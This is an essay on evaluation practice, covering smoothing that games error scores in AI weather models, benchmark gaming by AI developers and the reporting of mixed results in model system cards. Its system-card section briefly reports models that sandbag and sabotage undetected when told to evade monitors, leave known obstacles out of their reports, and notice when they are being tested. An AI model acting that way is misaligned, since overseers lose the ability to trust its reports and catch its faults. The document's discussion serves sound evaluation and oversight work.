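The problem became severe when developers began to train weather models directly on measures of forecast error. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) examined Pangu-Weather, which Huawei had trained on 43 years of past weather to minimise mean absolute error. Its forecasts had a grid spacing of about 28 km but lacked realistic detail at scales below roughly 500–700 km. Vertical air motion, which produces much of the active weather, was about 40% weaker than in a physics-based model with the same nominal resolution.

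Typhoon Doksuri shows the practical effect of smoothing. In July 2023 the pressure at its centre fell to 944 hPa, and lower pressure generally means a stronger storm. More than five days earlier, ECMWF's forecast was 957 hPa, while Pangu-Weather's was 986 hPa, a shallow low instead of a typhoon. Yet over a six-month test, Pangu-Weather's RMSE was similar to that of ECMWF's single forecast for the first three days and slightly better after that. Bonavita attributed part of this success to the smoothing but did not say how much.

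A formula shows how much a forecaster can gain by smoothing. Let F be the forecast's activity, meaning the typical size of its departures from normal weather, and let V be the activity of the real weather. If r is the anomaly correlation and the forecast has no overall bias, then

RMSE² = F² + V² − 2FVr

Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, split this error into two parts. The information error, |V − rF|, is how far the forecast undershoots or overshoots the departures that occurred. The noise error, F√(1 − r²), comes from predicted departures unrelated to the real ones. The squares of the two parts add up to RMSE². In these invented examples, V is 10 and r is 0.6.

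| Forecast | F | RMSE | Information error | Noise error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic activity | 10 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Departures cut by 40% | 6 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Departures increased by two thirds | 16.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 13.3 |

Cutting every departure by 40% reduces RMSE by about a tenth without adding any knowledge of the weather. Information error exposes this, but the last row shows that a forecaster could game that metric too by exaggerating departures. Bonavita and Geer recommend using information error alongside other metrics.

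When the method was applied to a year of GraphCast forecasts, GraphCast's advantage over ECMWF's forecast for 500 hPa geopotential height was real, worth about 12 hours of extra lead time. For temperature at 2 metres and other surface variables, ECMWF's information error was similar to GraphCast's or lower, which means that much of GraphCast's advantage in RMSE came from its weaker activity.

*Accuracy versus activity* (Ben Bouallègue, 2024) reports that ECMWF removed FuXi, a model from Fudan University, from its public charts because of this trade-off. After day five, FuXi gained a lot of accuracy by losing a lot of activity, and its forecasts resembled the average of an ensemble. ECMWF thought such forecasts had limited value for users, though a user who wanted only the lowest expected error might have disagreed.

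More than 200 experts met at a workshop in October 2025, and WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) reports their concern that the score used to train a model shapes its behaviour, with some scores making forecasts too smooth and others producing too much rain. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, ask whether it is circular to train and judge a model on the same score, and whether it would be unfair to judge it on a different one. They leave both questions open. They add that forecast providers have a reason to overrate their forecasts, and can do so even with objective scores by choosing the metrics, variables and periods that make the forecasts look best.

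### Recalibrating every model first

Gneiting and colleagues propose applying the same statistical correction to every model before comparing them. For example, the correction replaces a forecast of about 20 degrees with probabilities for a range of temperatures, based on what happened on the days when the model made that forecast. A higher forecast never leads to a lower range. They then score the corrected forecasts with the CRPS, which evaluates the whole range of predictions.

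They tested this on 10,000 simulated cases with four forecasts that contained exactly the same information but expressed it differently. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Score for 90th percentiles | CRPS after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw indicator of the weather | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean outcome | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median outcome | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
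| 90th percentile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

Each of the first three scores picks a different winner, while recalibration correctly produces a four-way tie.

On real forecasts for 2020, GraphCast still beat ECMWF's high-resolution forecast after recalibration, for surface pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time tested. This seems to conflict with Bonavita and Geer's surface results. The two studies cover different years and treat weak activity differently. Information error penalises a model for understating departures from normal, while recalibration can restore departures that a model consistently understates. A weather service that corrects its forecasts before publishing them therefore has more reason to follow Gneiting and colleagues than someone who uses the raw maps, where the weak storms remain.

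The method needs hundreds of cases, and it fits the correction to the same data used for scoring, which makes every model look slightly better than it is. It also handles one variable at one place at a time, so it can't show whether the wind and pressure in a forecast are consistent with each other.

A similar adjustment could help with chatbots. Model A answers 1.2% of harmful requests and refuses 4% of harmless ones, while Model B answers 0.6% and refuses 5%. B might be better at recognising harmful requests, or it might just have a lower threshold for refusing. If evaluators could adjust A's threshold until it also refused 5% of harmless requests, they could compare how many harmful ones each model answered. Few developers offer outsiders such a control, but developers could run the test themselves.

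### Ensemble scores and their blind spot

An ensemble can express doubt about a storm's position without blurring the storm, since each run can put a sharp storm in a different place. CRPS is a proper score, and Gneiting and colleagues argue that training and judging a model on proper scores is much less of a concern, because all such scores reward honest and precise probabilities. Bröcker and colleagues report that newer learned ensembles show very little smoothing.

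But forecasters usually calculate CRPS separately at each location. Suppose a storm will flood exactly one of two towns, with equal chances. In one ensemble, half the runs flood the first town and half flood the second. In another, each town floods independently with a 50% chance, so a quarter of the runs flood both towns and a quarter flood neither. Both ensembles give each town a 50% chance, so they get the same CRPS. An emergency planner with one rescue team would much prefer the first, because the second includes runs where both towns flood, which can't happen.

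Models trained on CRPS alone can develop faults of this kind. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) trained a version of its model that way and found too much fine-scale noise. The ensemble's spread was also too small, at only 75–89% of the level that would match its errors by day 15. Adding a second score, which compares the strength of weather patterns of different sizes, suppressed the noise. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes the opposite fault, too little fine detail, and also adds a score based on pattern size. These additions work, but each is another score that the model is trained to fit.

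### Checks of realism

Ben Bouallègue distinguishes three kinds of realism. A forecast can be close to what happened on a given day, it can have the right statistics on average, or it can obey the laws of physics. Ordinary scores measure the first, and comparisons of bias and activity measure the second. For the third he proposes falsification, which means checking a forecast for anything that physics rules out and rejecting the forecast if it contains any. Generative models can produce statistically plausible features that scores usually don't detect but that are obvious mistakes to someone who understands the weather.

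One such test uses the balance between wind and pressure. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow roughly along lines of equal pressure, at a speed that depends on how closely the lines are packed. Bonavita found that Pangu-Weather's winds and pressures became less consistent with each other at longer lead times. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) ran similar tests on GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. It found that most of the differences between the forecasts and real weather disappeared when the real weather was smoothed to the same degree, so most of the apparent physical fault in those three models was due to blurring.

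Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned such checks into a benchmark, *ExtremePhysBench*, with 25 physical measures and 820 extreme events. For one tropical cyclone, Meari, two forecasts differed by no more than 10% on each of 15 ordinary error measures, but by 9.5 points out of 100 on physical structure. No model was best on every measure. Aurora was best at the winds around a cyclone's core, and GraphCast was best at the core's warmth. The benchmark shows much more clearly what a model gets wrong, but once its scores become well known, developers can train for them too.

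Training a model to pass human review is harder because nobody decides in advance which faults the reviewers will look for. Bröcker and colleagues note that skilled people usually find problems such as rain over deserts by looking at the maps. They also cite a case study of Storm Ciarán, which hit Europe in November 2023. The learned models generally got the track right but made the winds too weak.

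People can also be confidently wrong. *The Jive Verification System and its Transformative Impact on Weather Forecasting Operations* (2024) reports that during the 2016 dry season, forecasters in Australia's Northern Territory, who had no access to verification results at the time, unknowingly made automated temperature forecasts worse by adjusting them. Once they saw the scores, they mostly left the automated forecasts alone, which gained them more than a day of skill at short lead times. Reviewers are good at noticing impossible weather, but someone still has to check whether their corrections help.

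### How AI developers can raise a benchmark score

AI developers have more ways to raise a score than weather forecasters do, partly because the test questions stay the same. The simplest way is to train a model on questions like those in the benchmark. Training on thousands of similar coding tasks may make a model a better programmer, or only better at that type of task. Evaluators can check by comparing the model's gains on the benchmark with its gains on new tests of the same ability.

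Leaked test items are a more serious problem, because a model can score well by memorising answers. In the invented comparison, B solves 60% of 500 coding tasks. If it had memorised the solutions to 50 typical tasks, it would solve the 20 of them it would otherwise have failed, raising its score to 64%, the same as A's.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can help reveal whether the answers leaked into a model's training data. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so it is impossible to score much above 93% without cheating. A model that often gives the same wrong answers as the key was probably trained on the key. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores, presumably because the scores stopped improving. Outsiders can seldom measure how common leaks are, because most developers don't publish their training data.

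Another method is to test many versions and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena, the voting site, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. That variant would then be expected to win 53% of votes against an equally good model, instead of 50%.

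Arena's operators disputed the paper's simulations and replied that any developer may submit as many variants as Arena has capacity for, and that a company that submits fewer isn't treated unfairly. Testing variants is also a normal way to find a better model, and if the winner's public rating uses only votes collected after the choice, it excludes the luck that helped that variant get chosen. But small developers still have fewer resources for testing variants, and readers can't judge a result well without knowing how many variants the developer tested and rejected.

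Developers can also choose favourable settings. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for agents with basic settings and for agents whose prompts, tools and supporting software have been optimised, because optimisation raises scores so much. Allowing more attempts also raises scores. If rerunning B changes its result on 40 of the 500 coding tasks, about 20 are new successes, so counting a task as solved if either attempt succeeds would lift B from 60% to 64%. Generous settings are reasonable in a test for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker would use them, but a comparison needs the same settings for both models.

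Evidence from 2026 shows how much scope developers have to report scores selectively, but not how often they do it. Lin and Lin's collection lacked about nine tenths of the possible scores, although many gaps must have innocent causes, such as a benchmark that is newer than the model. The repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that a developer who reported only a coding agent's best run could gain a few points without changing anything.

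### A limit based on perplexity

In late 2026 two leading AI companies disagreed over whether a single measure could support a limit on AI development. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grew. The suggested measure, perplexity, came from an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

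In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the loss. Lower is better for both. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. That drop means the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

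Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that much of modern AI's ability comes from this one process, so tracking it is key to understanding progress. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. This is a strong argument for measuring the loss, because nobody can write a benchmark for an unforeseen ability. OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, which guards against leaks. The loss is also a proper score, so a model can't improve it on average by misstating its probabilities.

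Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that limiting loss has three drawbacks. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results. Developers can change the loss through their choice of training methods and test format. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

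The table gives some of Kaplan's figures, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The index is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It relies mostly on Anthropic's own benchmarks, so its values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
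| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. A limit on loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable.

Companies also can't compare their losses directly, because each measures loss on its own code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75, and the second appears much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this if everyone used the same text.

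Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss alone are convincing, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan also prefers several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Their positions are therefore closer than the exchange suggests, though they differ on how much weight to give loss. A weakness of Anthropic's index is that outsiders can't examine most of the benchmarks behind it.

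Developers would also have a new reason to game either measure. They normally want a high score, but under a limit on capability they would benefit from making a model look weaker than it is, for example by measuring its loss on unusually difficult text. Kaplan's post suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, while The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay includes outside checks. An evaluator could prevent the easiest tricks by giving every company the same secret text and measuring loss per character, but would still need other tests to detect abilities gained through reinforcement learning.

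## What should a report on a mixed result contain?

Readers can detect selective reporting only if a developer publishes enough detail about its tests. AI companies put much of that detail in system cards (Google calls them model cards), which describe a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. Recent cards report losses, but many leave out information readers need to judge them.

### OpenAI's system cards

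OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about safety, including both a gain and a loss. According to the third, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to the fifth, bad behaviour was harder to detect from Astra's written reasoning than from Sol's. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. A reader needs both points, because a model that is harder to monitor could receive fewer flags for that reason alone.

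The card also mentions a loss on the image test for hateful content, which OpenAI says is not a statistically significant loss. It describes the other image results only as "generally improved", without saying which gains were significant. Chance can explain a gain as well as a loss of the same size, so a report should test both for significance.

OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, but the intervals don't correct for a bias against the older models. Attackers wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on a random 10% of prompts, independently of each other. If we keep only the prompts that defeated the old model, it refuses none of them and the new one refuses about 90%. OpenAI warns that the older models' low scores are expected for this reason. It also took half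 the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in training. This tests whether Astra can also resist unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't make the comparison with Sol fair. An evaluator could make it fair by collecting prompts without first testing them on either model.

The card handles several other problems well. In one test, attackers get several attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. This is closer to real misuse than an average over single attempts. OpenAI also dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions try to take over an AI agent, and explained that recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. In another prompt injection test, the model's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This rise of less than four percentage points cut failures from 3.77% to 0.21%, which is a skill of 0.94 against the older model.

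On 22 September 2026, after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had configured the test wrongly. It also updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions, so readers can compare later models with Astra on the same tests. Readers usually can't make such comparisons without reruns, and OpenAI warns them not to compare most scores directly with those in earlier cards.

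OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) followed within 11 weeks. Both cards have a section called "Blocker Deception", so readers would notice if the next card left it out. The November card also separates the tests that OpenAI uses to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold from "additional informational assessments". This makes it harder to dismiss a worrying result afterwards as merely informative, provided that OpenAI sorted the tests before it saw the results.

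In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that the overview of the November card lists several losses. The new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. They were also easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI changed what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for reporting the jailbreak losses plainly, but argues that tests become more misleading over time, so a model that only matches its predecessor's alignment scores is worse aligned. He doesn't show how much worse, and no significance test could, because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test would get the same good score every time. Evaluators can at least report how often each model mentions that it may be being tested.

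A report should give the number of test items as well as the score. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics to test whether a model can predict if an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI calls the test exploratory. If a model got 15 of 21 independent predictions right, or 71%, the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 50% to 86%, so the model might be doing no better than a coin toss. Results from the same academic may also resemble each other, which would make the interval wider.

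### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the results for safeguards and harmlessness as mixed compared with Mythos 5. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A capability score from Mythos and a refusal rate from Fable could both be accurate, yet no user would get that combination. Each row of a report therefore needs a label showing which configuration produced it.

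Small labelling errors can cause the same confusion. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Two days later it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max" to "high". Effort controls how much work a model puts into an answer, and Anthropic evidently tried more than one level. A report should give the results for every level tried, or use a level chosen in advance.

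The introduction to Anthropic's launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), says that the models work up to 30% faster than their predecessors and put Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours. The first figure is a maximum and the second is a single success, so a buyer can't use either to judge what to expect on an ordinary task. The models' system card has more for a critical reader, including an outside report on Mythos 5.2 by METR. The section list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the card also gives its assessment of alignment risk as a change from the previous one. That saves time for anyone who read the previous assessment, but other readers also need the starting level.

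In its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google reported that safety had worsened by 4.1% for text requests and 9.6% for requests with images, compared with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google deserves credit for publishing the losses, but it gave only the changes, not the starting levels, so readers couldn't tell whether failures were rare or common.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index gives only one date for each card, that of its publication or latest update. It lists the card for Gemini 4 Argon as updated on 13 October 2026. Someone who copied a score from that card in September would know to check it again, but would have to compare the two versions to find out whether the score had changed. OpenAI and Anthropic list corrections at the front of their cards, so readers don't have to make that comparison.

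### Comparisons by outsiders

An outside evaluator can run the same tests on models from rival developers. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It reported that when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American reference models with 8%. It also reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions.

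The first result is more useful because it gives both rates. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 60% against 5%, or 1.2% against 0.1%, so a reader has to find the rates elsewhere in the evaluation. CAISI doesn't sell models, but it is an American agency that compared American companies' models with a Chinese competitor's, so its choice of benchmarks needs the same scrutiny as a developer's.

The abstract of *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs* is a good example of a summary that includes losses. In the paper, university researchers Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) tested a small model from the Italian company Engineering. In the abstract, they report which rivals it beat and on which benchmarks, then where it lost. For example, the model matched or beat four other Italian models on six international benchmarks, but Velvet-14B beat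 it on a test of Italian language and culture. EngGPT2 also did worse than OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on most benchmarks. The researchers combine the results only after giving these details, once by score and once by rank, so readers can check whether the method of combining them matters.

Sassella and colleagues also compared the benchmarks that four developers had used in papers about their own models, and found that these varied considerably. They instead chose popular benchmarks from seven categories, published their code and listed the software versions. They checked some answers both strictly and flexibly, because a model can solve a problem and still put the answer in the wrong place.

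Settings can affect scores. When the researchers ran GPT-5 nano through Microsoft's cloud service, the service's safety filter blocked some prompts and stopped the test, so they changed the code to skip those prompts. This was sensible, but a blocked prompt can either count as a wrong answer or be left out of the total, and a report should state which was done and how many prompts were blocked. The abstract also doesn't identify which of the many wins are statistically significant. Two of the tests come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which sets only 30 problems a year, so a one-problem lead appears as 3.3 percentage points.

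*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences and found that only 16% gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare models. About half offered evidence that the benchmark measured the ability it was said to measure. Anyone with the item-level results can calculate a missing uncertainty interval later, but no calculation can correct a benchmark that tests exam technique instead of reasoning.

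### What existing guidance asks for

Four documents cover much of what a good report needs.

| Document | Scope | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (draft, January 2026) | Automated benchmarks | Decide what to measure before choosing a test, record the settings, report uncertainty and limit claims to what the test supports |
| NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) | Statistical analysis | Say whether a score describes only these items or a wider population of similar ones |
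| STREAM (2025) | Tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities | Explain the threat, the test items, the scoring, the efforts to get the model's best performance, the human baseline and the conclusion |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, safety and security chapter (2025) | The most capable models on the EU market | Give regulators evaluations that are rigorous and reproducible, with enough items and attention to statistical significance |

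In its second document, NIST calls accuracy on a fixed set of items benchmark accuracy, and accuracy on the wider population of items generalised accuracy. It estimates generalised accuracy with a statistical model that separates each AI model's ability from each item's difficulty, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for whole benchmarks. The statistical model can also help evaluators find unusual items. For example, an item that strong AI models fail and weak ones pass may have a wrong answer key. The intervals depend on how well the statistical model fits the data, so evaluators have to check the fit too.

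All four documents call for enough information for readers to understand how the evaluator obtained a score and how uncertain that score is. STREAM goes furthest on interpretation, because it asks developers to explain which results would have changed their conclusion. A developer that has written "above 60% we would add safeguards" can't easily decide after a score of 65% that the test was too easy. But STREAM covers only one kind of danger, while the EU code covers more. Signing the code is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act is binding.

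None of the four sets a standard layout for reporting on a model that wins some comparisons and loses others. A developer could follow all of them for each test and still put six gains on the first page and two losses on page 150. ECMWF's scorecards give gains and losses the same space, so the report below uses their layout.

### The report on Model A and Model B

Everything in this report is invented. The evaluators fix five rules before they run any test:

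- **Metrics.** All six are headline metrics, and later reports will list them in the same order.
- **Number of tests.** There are six, one for each comparison of A with B, so a difference is significant only if z exceeds 2.63.
- **Weights.** There are none, because the evaluators won't calculate an overall index.
- **Limit.** A model passes on harmful requests if the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of answering them is below 1%.
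- **Runs.** Each model gets one run, which the evaluators repeat only after a technical fault.

The table below gives A's lead in percentage points, which is negative where B did better. The last column shows the better model, in brackets if the lead is not significant. It shows an equals sign instead if the lead is less than half the margin on either side of it.

| Metric | Items | Model A | Model B | Older model | Skill of A and B | A's lead, with interval | Symbol |
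|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks solved | 500 | 64% | 60% | 50% | 0.28, 0.20 | 4.0 (−1.2 to 9.2) | (A) |
| Software repair tasks solved | 300 | 55% | 50% | 40% | 0.25, 0.17 | 5.0 (−2.6 to 12.6) | (A) |
| Mathematics problems solved | 200 | 70% | 75% | 60% | 0.25, 0.38 | −5.0 (−13.3 to 3.3) | (B) |
| Long-document questions answered correctly | 400 | 81% | 80% | 76% | 0.21, 0.17 | 1.0 (−3.9 to 5.9) | = |
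| Harmful requests answered | 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.40, 0.70 | −0.6 (−1.6 to 0.4) | (B) |
| Harmless requests refused | 1,000 | 4% | 5% | 5% | 0.20, 0.00 | 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.0) | = |

The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for six comparisons. For coding, the paired standard error is 1.99 points, so the margin is 2.63 × 1.99 = 5.2 points on either side of the 4-point lead. The ordinary interval would run from 0.1 to 7.9, which would make A look like the winner.

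Neither model meets the limit, because the upper bound is about 1.2% for B and 1.9% for A. A larger test might show that B meets it, but A would need a lower rate as well as more data. The other five metrics have no limit.

Both models run at their default temperature and a medium effort level. The report gives each model's exact version and the date of the test.

| Test | Conditions | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
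| Coding | One attempt, no web access | Hidden test programs |
| Software repair | One attempt of up to two hours with a command line, no web access | The project's own tests |
| Mathematics | One attempt, no tools | Comparison with an answer key |
| Long documents | One attempt, whole document supplied | Choice of four options |
| Harmful and harmless requests | One attempt, no filters outside the model | Two people who don't know which model replied |

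The last row shows two gaps between the test and real use, and the report has to mention both. Customers may use the model behind filters that block some harmful requests, so the measured rate could be too high. Attackers will also make more than one attempt, which could make the measured rate too low.

A summary at the top could read:

"This test couldn't show whether Model A or Model B is better. A did better in programming, and B did better in mathematics and on harmful requests, but these differences were all small enough to be luck. Neither model has yet been shown to meet the limit set before the test, which was to answer fewer than 1 in 100 harmful requests. A answered 12 of 1,000 and B answered 6."

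The summary doesn't use the word "significant", which many people take to mean "important". It also doesn't say that the models are equally good. That would be wrong, since the coding interval runs from A being 1 point worse to A being 9 points better.

A buyer may also want to know whether to replace the older model. Comparing A and B with it on every metric would add 12 tests, for a total of 18, and raise the threshold to a z of 2.98. Even without pairing, four of the 12 differences exceed it. A beats the older model in coding (z = 4.5) and software repair (3.7), and B beats it in coding and mathematics (3.2 each). If the evaluators had planned these tests, the summary could have added that both new models are better at coding than the older one, which may be the most useful finding for someone still using it.

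### The cost of repeated runs

Long agent tasks are expensive, and a small laboratory may be unable to run each model ten times. It can still report its uncertainty honestly if each model attempts every task once. The paired differences then reflect both the choice of tasks and the randomness of each run, so the interval includes both. Repeating the runs makes the interval narrower.

Adding new tasks may reduce the variance with fewer attempts than repeating runs. In the invented coding comparison, running each model four times instead of once would reduce the variance by 30% and take 3,000 extra attempts. Adding about 215 tasks would reduce it by the same amount with only 430 extra attempts. Someone has to write the new tasks, but they also cover more kinds of work. Extra runs are better when good tasks are scarce or when a customer cares about reliability on a particular job.

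An evaluator who can do neither can publish the smallest difference the test was likely to detect. For coding, with six comparisons and an 80% chance of detection, that is (2.63 + 0.84) × 1.99, or about 7 points. Readers can then see that the test was too small to confirm a 4-point lead.

### Readers who want one number

Journalists and managers will often ask for a single score, and if the report doesn't contain one, they may calculate their own. The evaluators could offer the plain average, 77.5 for A and 76.6 for B. This would be accurate but would suggest a ranking that reverses when we average the skill scores instead.

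A better single number for this report is the count of significant differences between A and B, which is zero. It is easy to quote and doesn't suggest a winner. It needs the summary beside it, because a reader who saw only the zero might conclude that the choice doesn't matter.

Readers with a specific use in mind need the relevant rows rather than an average of all of them. A company that wants help with programming can look at the first two rows, where A leads by 4 and 5 points, and try A first in its own trial. The evaluators could also announce now that their next report will pool those two rows, measured on new tasks.

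### Results too dangerous to publish

Some test items could help an attacker, and a detailed account of a successful jailbreak certainly could. This is a good reason to withhold prompts and answers, but seldom a reason to withhold the number of items, the score or the interval. For example, OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe gives the number of experimental results and where they came from, but not the results.

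Evaluators can also design tests that are safer to describe. In a Sequitur Research test that Turner quotes from the same card, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, which stood in for dangerous ones, in simulated laboratory work. Readers can learn what the model did without learning how to make a weapon. But the test can't establish whether success with a harmless organism would carry over to a dangerous one, so readers have to judge that themselves.

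A developer can also use secrecy as an excuse to hide a bad result. One safeguard is to keep the row in the table, mark it "withheld" and give the reason, so that readers know a result exists. Another is to let an outsider see everything. The EU code partly does this: companies send a full report to the European Commission's AI Office and may publish only a summary. The public then has to trust the regulator, but the developer no longer decides alone what to leave out.

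For A and B, the evaluators could withhold the wording of the 16 harmful requests that at least one model answered and still publish how many of each model's answers concerned weapons, fraud or insults.
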